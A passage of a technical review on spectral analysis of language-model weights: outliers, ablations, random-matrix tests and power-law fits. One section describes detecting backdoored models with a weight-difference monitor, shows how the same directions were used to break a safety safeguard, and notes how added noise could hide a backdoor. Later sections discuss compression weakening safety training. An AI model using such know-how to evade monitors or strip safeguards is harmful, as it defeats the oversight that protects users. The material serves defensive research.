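In August 2026, Dewage and colleagues published the largest recent count of outliers in language models. They analysed attention matrices from eleven models: BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, OPT-125M, the 7- and 8-billion-weight versions of LLaMA 1, 2 and 3, Mistral-7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-3-mini. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, and these outliers held 88% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The average value matrix had 1,392 outliers.

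In models with grouped-query attention, the counts for value matrices were much lower, at 219 per layer in LLaMA-3-8B. Dewage and colleagues conclude that these matrices behave differently, with their learned structure spread over many singular values.

More than a third of a matrix's singular values is a suspicious number of outliers, and the paper's low variance estimate, described earlier, inflates it. Dewage and colleagues call their cut-off the standard Marchenko–Pastur one. With γ for the longer side divided by the shorter, that is

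squared cut-off = estimated variance × (1 + √γ)²

For a purely random square matrix, this puts the cut-off at 1.14 instead of 2, so about 31% of the singular values count as outliers. The "random" column in the table extends this calculation to other shapes. Its values were calculated for this report from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the paper has no random-matrix control.

| Matrix | Shape | Outliers if random (energy) | Outliers reported (energy) |
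|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,287 (72%) | 1,519 (88%) |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,287 (72%) | 1,392 (79%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 (25%) | 341 (75%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 (25%) | 219 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B value | 512 × 3,584 | 46 (15%) | 73 (26%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 256 × 1,536 | 26 (18%) | 27 (18%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 11 (15%) | 13 (16%) |

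The two smallest Qwen models match the random calculation almost exactly, in both count and energy. This is good evidence that the formula above produced the reported numbers. It also means this test can't distinguish those value matrices from random ones.

Matrix shape alone predicts nearly all of the drop in outlier count under grouped-query attention. From LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B, the count falls by 1,173 for value matrices and by 1,149 for random matrices of the same two shapes. The data therefore give little evidence of a different regime. Comparisons between matrices of the same shape are safer. In LLaMA-3-8B, key matrices have more outliers than value matrices, and those outliers hold a much larger share of the energy, so the structure of key matrices is probably more concentrated. But subtracting the random count from the reported one would not give the true number of outliers, because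 strong outliers raise the median and move the cut-off.

Dewage and colleagues also looked for weights more than four standard deviations from zero, and for unusually large rows and columns. The paper's table of extreme weights seems to repeat the counts of outlier singular values by mistake. It lists 49,133 for the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, or about 1,535 in each of the 32 layers, but the ablations removed 883,337 extreme weights from the same matrices. The results for rows and columns are more convincing. In LLaMA-2-7B, column 2,533 of the query matrix is more than four standard deviations larger than average in all 32 layers. About one in eight random matrices with 4,096 columns would have a column that large, and it would almost never be the same column in every layer.

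### What the ablations show

Dewage and colleagues then deleted singular values and tested the models on HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a text), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MMLU (exam questions). When they deleted all 112,458 singular values above the cut-off in Mistral-7B, its score fell from 81.4% to 25.6% on HellaSwag, from 62.7% to 26.9% on MMLU and from 82.3% to 50.8% on PIQA. The new scores are all close to what random guessing would give.

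The deleted values made up 34% of the singular values in the model's attention matrices and held most of the energy. In a random network of the same shape, about 91,000 singular values would have been above the cut-off. The experiment therefore shows that Mistral cannot function without the strongest third of its attention directions, but not how much the true outliers contribute, because the deletion also removed a large part of the bulk.

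For comparison, the researchers deleted randomly chosen singular values below the cut-off in the LLaMA models, but not in Mistral. In LLaMA-2-7B they deleted 186,273, the same number as there were above the cut-off. HellaSwag fell only from 76.0% to 71.0%, but MMLU fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about 60% of its margin over guessing. The singular values below the cut-off hold only 12% to 21% of each matrix's energy, so deleting them is a smaller change than deleting the outliers, and one would expect milder damage. The large drop in MMLU is surprising because the method treats the deleted directions as noise.

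The value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B were even more sensitive. Deleting 7,013 singular values from below the cut-off lowered MMLU from 66.0% to 25.4% and HellaSwag from 82.1% to 64.9%. Deleting 47,676 from the attention-output matrices lowered MMLU by only 5.4 points. Shape again explains part of the difference. A square matrix has many singular values near zero, which can be deleted with little effect, while a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix has hardly any. By a rough count, the deletions removed about 15% of the energy of the value matrices and 8% of the energy of the attention-output matrices. That factor of two is too small to explain an MMLU loss more than seven times as large. Each value head in this model serves four query heads, which may have increased the damage. Dewage and colleagues used one random selection per experiment and note that a full study would average over several.

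### Deleting the strongest one per cent

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (September 2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, deleted far fewer directions and had better controls. They selected the strongest 1% of directions in each attention head or feedforward matrix (two in a head with 128 directions), without estimating a noise variance. They edited nine to twelve layers per model, from the middle or later part of the network, and chose the layers from the weights alone before running any benchmarks.

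Their main control is a change to the matrix with the same singular values but random directions. If deleting the strongest directions did damage only because the change was large, the control would do as much damage. The researchers tested four models on five reasoning benchmarks. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletion did more damage than the average of five of these controls, and 18 of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks when the researchers edited only the query and key matrices.

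| Model | Intact | Strongest 1% deleted | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 35.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.2 | 38.8 | 62.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 57.3 | 34.2 | 54.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 54.2 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

Editing matrices other than the query and key matrices also hurt performance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 25.1 points after the query-key edit, 14.7 after the same edit to value and attention-output matrices, and 17.2 after the edit to feedforward matrices. It fell by 2.6 points in the random control. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.08 to 0.14 in these experiments, so an ablation study that measured only perplexity would have found almost no effect.

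The damage also extended beyond maths. After the query-key edit, accuracy at identifying which earlier person or thing a word refers to fell from 73.6% to 61.8% in long texts, while instruction-following fell only from 71.4% to 67.9%. On 400 examples, the share of attention that the edited heads put on the relevant tokens fell by 18 points, and the rate at which the model assigned a value to the wrong person or variable rose by 21 points. Shihab and colleagues treat the link between these two changes as descriptive because they did not manipulate attention separately. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that the strongest query-key directions help a head find the right earlier token.

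An attention score depends on the product of the query and key matrices, and the strongest directions of a product can differ from those of its factors. Shihab and colleagues therefore designed a second edit to remove the strongest directions of the product, while changing the weights no more in total than the first edit did. Scores fell by another 2.6 to 3.2 points.

The random control leaves one possibility open. Networks can come to depend on random weights that training never touched, so perhaps these models had built on strong directions that were there from the start. A second measurement in the paper makes this unlikely. The participation ratio gives the approximate number of directions that share a matrix's energy:

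(sum of s²)² / (sum of s⁴)

The ratio is 128 if all 128 singular values are equal, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. The median ratio for the query-key product of a single head in Llama-3.1-8B was 6.2. A calculation from the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 120 for a product of two random matrices of the same shape, so an untrained head has no small group of dominant directions. The ratio also stays the same if all the weights are scaled by the same factor, so it doesn't require estimating the variance.

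Changes in the participation ratio may also be an early sign of what a model is learning. Shihab and colleagues trained twelve small networks on modular arithmetic and tracked both the ratio and the accuracy. The ratio completed 80% of its total change a median of 360 updates before accuracy did. These were toy tasks, so the lead time in a language model could be quite different.

### Subtracting the starting weights

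The direction of strength 0.9 was invisible because of the random matrix around it. If the starting weights are available, subtracting them removes that matrix:

ΔW = W − W₀ = 0.9 × u vᵀ

The largest singular value of ΔW is now 0.9, all the others are zero, and the singular vectors are exactly u and v.

Subtracting the starting weights W₀ is harder for a model's main training, because developers rarely release them and weight decay shrinks them during training. If decay has reduced the random part to two-thirds of its original size, subtracting all of W₀ leaves a third of it with the sign reversed. The bulk of that remainder's singular values would run from 0 to 0.67, but the learned direction would still stand out at about 1.02. Subtracting a copy of W₀ scaled down to match the decay would be better.

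The subtraction is easier for fine-tuned models, since the original model is often public, and it is also most necessary for them. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1 with Tulu-3, a version of it trained further to be an assistant. Their spectra were nearly identical, while Llama-2's was clearly different. The paper uses this stability to trace which base model a given model comes from.

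Borodin and colleagues found the same when they trained OLMo 2 models further on mathematics, code or instructions. Replacing the adapted models' singular values with those from before the extra training did not change the models' quality. The new abilities came from changes in the singular vectors, which an outlier count does not measure.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned the subtraction into a monitoring method for fine-tuned language models. It needs the base model but none of the fine-tuning data:

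1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, for the attention-output and down-projection matrices of every layer. These two matrices write directly into the vector that passes from layer to layer.
2. Take the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. A model with 32 layers then has 1,280 directions to watch.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary traffic and record, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
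4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs, because new highs and lows become rarer. With n ordinary inputs in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n. With 1,280 directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2,560/n, which falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can be much lower, since one unusual input often sets records in several directions at once.

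Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses, with false-alarm rates of at most 0.7% on ordinary traffic. It flagged 67% in the remaining set-up, where the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". These were common in the ordinary traffic, so the recorded ranges already covered them. Detection was much better when the researchers repeated the experiment with different trigger words.

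The method was also run without subtracting the base model, to test directly whether the subtraction matters. The table shows the share of triggered responses flagged in five models whose backdoors came from poisoned human-feedback training. The last column shows results for a simpler method, which flags inputs that produce unusually large differences between the two models' activations.

| Model | With subtraction (under 2% false alarms) | Without subtraction (about 10%) | Size of activation difference (2%) |
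|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 7.4% | 97.4% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 43.1% | 51.8% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |

Without subtraction, the monitor did no better than chance on trojan1, even though it was allowed more false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect noise from the random initialization, which would fit the threshold at t = 1. Another likely reason is that directions from the main training already filled the top 20 places. Subtraction deals with both problems. The size of the activation difference fails because ordinary safety training also changes how the model reacts to harmful requests, and a single number can't separate that change from the backdoor.

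An important direction may not be the strongest in its matrix. In trojan5, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest, so someone who examined only the top few would have missed it.

Detection was less consistent for unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. The monitor flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books and 95% of responses to harmful questions in a model trained to suppress such content, but only 36% of responses about dangerous biology and computer security in a third model. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the same directions to undo a safeguard. They changed the activations along these directions and added a short prefix to the prompt, which raised the success rate of attacks on the model with suppressed harmful content from 9.6% to 82.1%.

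They then used the method to look for undocumented behaviour in three public assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each on a million conversations, collected those with the most extreme values in each direction, and had another language model describe what they had in common. In Qwen, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a separate test on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. However, the number of directions is a poor guide to what was in the training data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, but no direction matched it.

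This kind of search can find a backdoor only if the trigger occurs in the conversations. Live monitoring needs the trigger to be rare in the calibration traffic, because a common trigger becomes part of the normal range. Both methods require the true base model. A developer could also try to hide a change by adding random noise to the weights before release, which would give the difference its own bulk of singular values. By the same threshold as before, noise with a tenth of the standard deviation of the original random weights would hide any direction weaker than 0.1 in a square matrix.

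## Whether the random-looking part of the spectrum is random

Most of a trained matrix's singular values usually still lie inside the bulk. The Marchenko–Pastur law is a weak test of whether these values are leftover noise, because it predicts only how many fall in each range. Physicists have two finer tests, one of the gaps between neighbouring singular values and one of the individual entries of the singular vectors.

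### Gaps between neighbouring singular values

The singular values of a random matrix rarely come very close together. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix shows why. If its diagonal entries are a and c and its off-diagonal entry is b, the gap between its two eigenvalues is

√((a − c)² + 4b²)

(The squared singular values of W are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀW, so the same reasoning applies to them.) The gap is tiny only if a − c and b are both tiny, and two coincidences at once are unlikely. For Gaussian entries of suitable variance, and with the average gap set to 1, a gap of size s has the probability density

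p(s) = (πs/2) × exp(−πs²/4)

This formula is the Wigner surmise, which Eugene Wigner first presented at a nuclear physics conference in 1956, according to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026). *Surmise for random matrices' level spacing distributions beyond nearest-neighbors* (Shir, Martinez-Azcona and Chenu, 2025) explains that it is exact for 2 × 2 matrices and a good approximation for larger ones. If the singular values were scattered independently, the density would be exp(−s) instead, and about 9.5% of gaps would be smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 0.8% under the Wigner surmise.

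Singular values are more crowded in some parts of the spectrum than in others, so the raw gaps can't be compared with the formula directly. Researchers first "unfold" the spectrum by smoothing it into a curve and replacing each singular value with the number of singular values below it, as estimated from the curve. The average gap is then 1 everywhere.

The comparison is usually a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the measured and predicted cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability that data from the predicted distribution would differ by at least that much. A small p-value is evidence against randomness.

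A related measurement, the number variance, covers longer distances. It is the variance in the number of unfolded singular values across windows that hold L of them on average. If the singular values were independent, the variance would be L. For a random matrix, it grows only with the logarithm of L. At L = 10, the variance would be 10 for independent values and about 0.9 for a random matrix.

### Entries of singular vectors

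The singular vectors of a purely random matrix have no preferred coordinates. If such a vector has length 1 and m entries, the entries look like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. Physicists call this the Porter–Thomas distribution:

p(x) = √(m/2π) × exp(−mx²/2)

For m = 512, the standard deviation is 0.044. An entry of 0.5 would be 11 standard deviations from zero and would show that the vector singles out one neuron.

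The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works here too, but its standard tables give the wrong p-values. The squared entries must sum to 1, so the entries aren't independent and they fit the Gaussian slightly too well. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) corrects for this by generating 50,000 random unit vectors and using their distances from the Gaussian as the reference.

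A simpler check is the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries. It is about 3/m for a random vector of length m and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry.

### Results for image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues ran the first study to use both tests in 2022. They trained three copies of the 512-neuron MLP from different random starts, a wider MLP, and a small convolutional network (a type that slides small filters across an image), all on CIFAR-10. They also downloaded three larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs: AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19.

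Tests of the gaps in the spectra of 22 weight matrices against the Wigner surmise did not reject it for any matrix at the 5% level, and the lowest p-value was 0.16. The number variance also grew logarithmically, with only small differences between trained and untrained weights.

The agreement is closer than expected, even for random matrices. If the test were perfectly calibrated, 22 random matrices would all have p-values of 0.16 or more only about 2% of the time. The test probably rejects less often than its nominal 5%, likely because unfolding uses the same singular values as the test and so removes some of their variation.

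The singular vectors were more informative. In the fully connected layers of the wider MLP, AlexNet and VGG19, vectors with small and intermediate singular values looked Gaussian, and only those with the largest singular values clearly did not. The inverse participation ratio also departed from the random baseline for the largest singular values. In one convolutional layer, vectors at both ends of the spectrum departed from the Gaussian, but Thamm and colleagues consider that result less reliable because the matrix is small.

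They also trained the MLP in different regimes. The version with the strongest feature learning had non-Gaussian vectors at both ends of the spectrum. The lazily trained version passed every test, and its singular values still followed the Marchenko–Pastur law almost exactly. Yet it classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 55.2% after ordinary training.

Resetting the lazy network's second layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. That layer had learned something useful, but the change was too small to show against the random starting weights. In the difference between the trained and starting weights, the singular vectors with the largest singular values were clearly non-Gaussian.

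The tests by Thamm and colleagues support the claim that most of a trained weight matrix is hard to tell apart from a random matrix. This is weaker than their conclusion that most of the matrix contains no relevant information.

### Why passing is weak evidence

The spacing test is insensitive. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* explains that the Wigner surmise holds for a very wide class of large matrices, and this universality makes the test easy to pass. For example, the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which Wigner studied, follow from fixed physical laws and are not drawn at random, but their spacings still match the formula.

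Adding a learned direction to a random matrix barely affects the test. It can't move any singular value past the old position of the value two places away, so the bulk keeps nearly the same local pattern. The outliers contribute only a few gaps. Even if a tenth of the gaps in a 512 × 512 matrix came from independently scattered values, the expected discrepancy would be about 0.02, well below the roughly 0.06 required to reject at the 5% level.

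The test also ignores the singular vectors. Suppose the singular values of a random matrix were used as the entries of a diagonal matrix. The gaps between them would still match the Wigner surmise, even though the new matrix is highly ordered, with each output depending on exactly one input.

The Porter–Thomas test would flag that matrix, but it only detects vectors whose entries have an unusual distribution. A learned direction that involves many neurons, with positive and negative weights of varying size, can look just like a random vector.

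Both tests can miss a large amount of stored information. Take 5,120 pairs of random vectors of length 1 in 512 dimensions, where each v is a question and its partner u is the answer, and build a 512 × 512 matrix by adding up all the pairs:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u₅₁₂₀v₅₁₂₀ᵀ

To look up an answer, we multiply W by a question and pick the u that has the largest dot product with the output. The right answer scores about 1, while the others scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The lookup is right more than 99% of the time. Yet the gaps between the matrix's singular values follow the Wigner surmise, its singular vectors are Gaussian, and its spectrum ends only about 5% beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Language models have to store many facts that are largely unrelated, so some of what they store could plausibly look random in the same way.

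The extreme case is the earlier example of a network that perfectly copies a random "teacher". The copy's matrices are themselves random matrices, so no test of their statistics could detect the training. Subtracting the copy's starting weights doesn't help, because the difference between two independent random matrices is another random matrix, with entries √2 times larger.

Thamm and colleagues argue that their approach works for image classification because the rules in those datasets fit into a low-rank matrix, and they leave open how far it applies to other problems.

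Different tests can also give conflicting results on the same weights. *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses entanglement entropy, a measure from quantum physics that is high when a reshaped matrix spreads its energy evenly over many directions. The entropy reached its theoretical maximum in parts of the query and value matrices, as expected of random weights, but the underlying singular values still departed from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

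### Language models depart at both ends

Staats and colleagues extended the analysis to three language models: BERT, the 410-million-weight version of Pythia, and Llama-3.1-8B. Pythia is especially useful because its developers published copies of the weights from throughout training. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the Marchenko–Pastur bulk from its empirical variance and looked for singular values outside it.

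Departures from the law depended heavily on the type of matrix. In all three models, query matrices had much larger outliers than attention-output matrices, which mostly stayed close to the law. Key and value matrices also had large outliers. The feedforward matrices in BERT and Pythia had singular values both above and below the bulk. In Llama, the key, value, gate-projection and up-projection matrices had singular values below the bulk, but the down-projection matrix did not. Departures also varied with depth. Pythia's block 20 had many more large singular values than its block 2.

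To check whether these departures reflect learning, the researchers compared each matrix with the data that passes through it. They ran text through the model, recorded the inputs to the matrix, and computed their covariance matrix, which describes how the inputs vary together. Its eigenvectors f are the main directions of variation. For each right singular vector v of the weight matrix, the overlap is the closest match:

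overlap = largest value of |v · f| over all eigenvectors f

Two unrelated sets of directions would typically have an overlap of about 0.12 in BERT's 768 dimensions and 0.06 in Llama's 4,096. In BERT's up-projection matrix in block 10, the overlap was above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and much lower in the bulk. Llama's query matrix had high overlap only at its large outliers. The attention-output matrices in block 10 of Pythia and Llama had no outliers and no notable overlap, although Pythia's block 15 had some overlap at the largest singular values.

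Alignment between the singular vectors and the data is better evidence than the spectrum alone, because growth or decay in the weights' overall scale would not produce it. It may also explain why small singular values matter. A matrix's output along a direction depends on the singular value multiplied by how much the inputs vary along that direction, so a direction with half the typical singular value has a larger effect than average if the inputs vary three times as much as is typical along it.

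In Pythia's saved copies, the largest singular directions of every matrix type had begun to align with the data after 1,000 training steps. The smallest singular directions of the feedforward matrices aligned only late in training. The attention-output matrix aligned early and then lost that alignment, so its final state looks random even though training had changed it.

### Deleting one tenth of the spectrum at a time

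Staats and colleagues next ablated the spectrum a tenth at a time to test which parts Pythia uses, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every matrix type. For query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily from the largest tenth to the smallest. Attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values mattered much.

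In the up-projection and down-projection matrices, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. Matrix shape can't explain this. In a random matrix with an aspect ratio of 0.25, the smallest tenth holds about 3% of the energy, which is far more than the 0.1% it holds in a square matrix but still less than any other tenth. Deleting it would therefore do the least damage to a network that used all directions equally.

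Some of the directions that matter most to a feedforward layer are among those with the smallest singular values. Compressing a model by keeping only the largest singular values can therefore remove important directions, and a search for large outliers would miss them.

### Random-looking layers that a network needs

A network may also depend on layers that look random. Staats and colleagues tested this by deleting singular values from the hidden layers of their lazily trained MLP and its ordinary counterpart. Deleting the smallest 20% had a negligible effect on the ordinary network but clearly reduced the lazy one's accuracy, even though that accuracy was lower to begin with. The gap between them closed only when 90% of the singular values were gone and both networks performed at chance.

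The frozen layers in their other experiment are a clearer case, because training never changed them. Any other random numbers would have worked equally well at the start of training, but by the end the network depended on these specific ones.

The phrase "random part" therefore tends to conflate three claims. A matrix is statistically random if it passes tests such as those above. It is unchanged by training if it still equals its starting weights, apart from weight decay. It is unused if deleting it does not reduce the network's performance. The first claim requires a statistical test, the second a comparison with the starting weights, and the third an ablation.

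| Case | Statistically random? | Unchanged by training? | Unused by the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers of an MLP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden layers of the lazy MLP | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Perfect copy of a random teacher | Yes | No | No |
| Pythia's attention-output matrix, block 10 | Largely | No | Partly |

The signs of the weights are a large-scale example of randomness left over from initialization. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, split trained matrices into signs and sizes. They did this for two image classifiers and for TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small language model trained to hold conversations. They cut blocks out of the matrices of signs and compared their singular values with those of coin flips. The two were nearly indistinguishable. (Cutting a matrix into blocks makes weak structure harder to detect, as with FARMS, so the full matrices could contain more.)

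They then trained a transformer from scratch and tracked how many weights changed sign. The share stayed well below the 50% expected if the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones. A weight can change sign only by passing through zero, and few weights do so more than once. Sign changes were rarer in larger models, across sizes from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights.

Persistent signs show that the initialization is still present in a large model's trained weights, but they are a poor measure of how much training has changed those weights. If training added independent random updates as large as the initial weights, only 25% of the signs would flip, even though half of the matrix's energy would come from the updates.

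Training can reduce a network's dependence on its bulk. *SLORR* (2026) compresses a 135-million-weight Llama-style model by keeping only the largest singular values. With 90% of the parameters left, perplexity rose from 20.0 to 30.3, and with 70% left it rose to 120. A version trained with a penalty that encourages low-rank matrices had a slightly worse perplexity before compression, 20.8. With 90% of the parameters left, its perplexity rose only to 21.7, which shows that it relies much less on its small singular values.

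Compressing the matrices to 90% of their original size in that experiment deleted more than 10% of their singular values. A compressed matrix is stored as two thin factors, and for a square matrix these together take up 90% of the original size when only 45% of the singular values remain. The result is consistent with the damage that Dewage and colleagues caused by deleting directions below their cut-off.

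### Before and after fine-tuning

Researchers had disagreed about whether small singular values matter in language models. Some found deleting them hurt performance, while others found it could even help. Staats and colleagues noticed that only the first group had fine-tuned its models, which it did before deleting anything.

They tested how the order of deletion and fine-tuning affects BERT's performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In one condition, they deleted a tenth of the singular values from all matrices except the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and then fine-tuned the model. In the other, they fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards.

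Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values lowered accuracy whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation between five training runs, but deleting it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values and their vectors.

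The order effect could also arise because a model that loses part of its spectrum before fine-tuning can recover as all its remaining weights adapt, while a model that loses the same part afterwards cannot. The frozen-layer experiment shows how strongly a network can come to depend on parts that training never changed, so the order effect could appear even if fine-tuning had stored nothing in the small singular values. In Pythia, deleting small singular values from the feedforward matrices was harmful even without fine-tuning.

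A fairer test would keep the deletion after fine-tuning in both cases. One could replace the smallest tenth of the fine-tuned matrix with the corresponding part of the original matrix instead of with zeros. If accuracy still fell, the fine-tuned version of those directions must have contained something the original lacked.

In the abstract of the final version, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Staats and colleagues make the narrower claim that the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, an undated student-style project on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, found the same effect early in fine-tuning, but the effect faded with longer training. If fine-tuning stored its results in the small singular values, one would expect their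 importance to grow with more training.

### Compression and safety training

In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, Staats and colleagues warn that pruning an already aligned model risks "destroying the alignment". Developers fine-tune language models to refuse harmful requests, among other things. If that training also relies on small singular values, compressing the finished model could remove the safeguards while leaving most of its abilities intact.

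This is an inference from BoolQ. The study didn't test a model with safety training, measure refusals, or compare the loss of safeguards with the loss of other abilities. Later work sometimes overlooks this. *SMoA* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing that deleting small singular values raises perplexity "especially after alignment or downstream fine-tuning". *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) is more careful, suggesting only as a conjecture that compression methods may partly overwrite safety training.

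Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Decomposed Trust*. They compressed Llama-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B with three methods based on singular values and measured several kinds of trustworthy behaviour. The compressed Llama models leaked more personal details from earlier in a conversation, with or without examples in the prompt of the model refusing to share them. Their accuracy at judging whether an action was wrong fell by up to 40%, and two of the three methods made predictions less fair across groups. But the models also reproduced fewer email addresses from their training data and were often more robust to inputs altered to cause mistakes.

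Asante and colleagues attribute the extra leaks to damaged safety mechanisms, but the Llama model they compressed was the base version, which had not had the chat version's safety training. A general loss of ability is a simpler explanation, since a model that understands less will also make worse moral judgements and copy fewer addresses correctly. The deletions were also far larger than a tenth of the spectrum. The methods kept between 30% and 70% of the sum of the singular values, and in a random square matrix even keeping 70% of the sum would delete more than half of the singular values.

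Developers often fine-tune a model again after compressing it, and fine-tuning can itself weaken safety behavior. In the same study, fine-tuning the uncompressed 7-billion-weight Llama-2 base model on mathematics raised the share of immoral actions it accepted under jailbreak prompts from 10.2% to 91.8%. An experiment on whether deleting small singular values harms safety training would need to separate the effect of deletion from that of any later fine-tuning. It would also need a control that deletes the same amount of energy from elsewhere in the spectrum.

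## Heavy-tailed spectra and the power-law exponent

Some trained matrices have no clear bulk. Their squared singular values thin out gradually, from many small ones to a few very large ones, with no edge where noise ends and signal begins. Martin and Mahoney reported such spectra in nearly every large model they examined in 2018, including the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception. They described the fall-off with a power law. If λ is a squared singular value, its density in the tail is proportional to

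λ^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ cuts the density to an eighth when α = 3, but only to a quarter when α = 2. Researchers have since used α as a score for how well a layer is trained, and it can be computed from the weights alone.

### From random to heavy-tailed

Martin and Mahoney sort spectra into five stages:

1. Random-like: the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.
2. Bleeding-out: a few values lie just beyond the upper edge.
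3. Bulk plus spikes: clear outliers stand apart from the bulk.
4. Bulk-decay: the edge of the bulk blurs into a tail.
5. Heavy-tailed: the tail takes over and no separate bulk remains.

A sixth state, rank collapse, is a failure in which one or a few directions dominate and the rest of the matrix shrinks to almost nothing. The theory is called heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is anything that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, and here it comes from the training process itself, without an added penalty.

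In their main experiment, Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet repeatedly and changed only the batch size, the number of images used in each training step. As they lowered it from 500 to 2, the spectra went from random-like to heavy-tailed and accuracy on new images rose. This fits the theory, but the batch size could have affected the tail and the accuracy separately. Smaller batches make training noisier, which could improve accuracy in some other way and produce the heavy tail only as a by-product.

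A better test is to adjust learning rates based on α and see whether training improves. A method called TempBalance gives higher learning rates to layers with a larger α, on the assumption that they are undertrained. Hu and colleagues ran it on four image classifiers, once with the usual α and once with their correction for matrix shape. The correction raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, for example from 79.03% to 79.35% in one network. This suggests that α is related to training quality, because measuring it more accurately shouldn't help otherwise, but the gains are small.

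### Fitting alpha

A power law can describe only the tail, so the first step is to choose a cutoff, λ_min. The maximum-likelihood estimate from the k values above it is

α = 1 + k / (sum of ln(λ/λ_min))

Suppose the values above a cutoff of 4 are 20, 10, 6 and 5. Dividing each by 4 and taking natural logarithms gives four numbers that add up to 3.15, so α is 1 + 4/3.15, or 2.27. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Charles Martin develops, repeats this fit for different cutoffs and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted curve. Other researchers fix k, the number of values above the cutoff, in advance, which makes the formula the Hill estimator. Zhang and colleagues always use the upper half of the spectrum.

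The formula returns a value of α for any list of numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. The table gives the α it returns for purely random matrices, calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

| Random matrix | α from the upper half | α from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

A random spectrum ends at a sharp edge, so the fitted α rises as the lower cutoff moves closer to that edge. Fitting the upper half of a random square matrix's spectrum gives an α of almost exactly 2, the value that the theory associates with ideal training. In WeightWatcher's scheme, values above about 5 or 6 mean a layer is close to random. These thresholds don't apply to an α computed with a different cutoff, and any α needs to be compared with that of a random matrix of the same shape, fitted the same way.

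Hu and colleagues found that a layer's shape affects α in real architectures. In two untrained image classifiers, the usual method gave some layers a much higher α than others, and the α of the final layer rose when they widened the network. Their block-cutting correction removed these differences, but it requires choosing a block size, which can change the results. In the LLaMA-7B pruning test described earlier, perplexity was 96 without the correction, 79 to 87 with blocks of 2,000 × 2,000, and 88 to 99 with blocks of 500 × 500.

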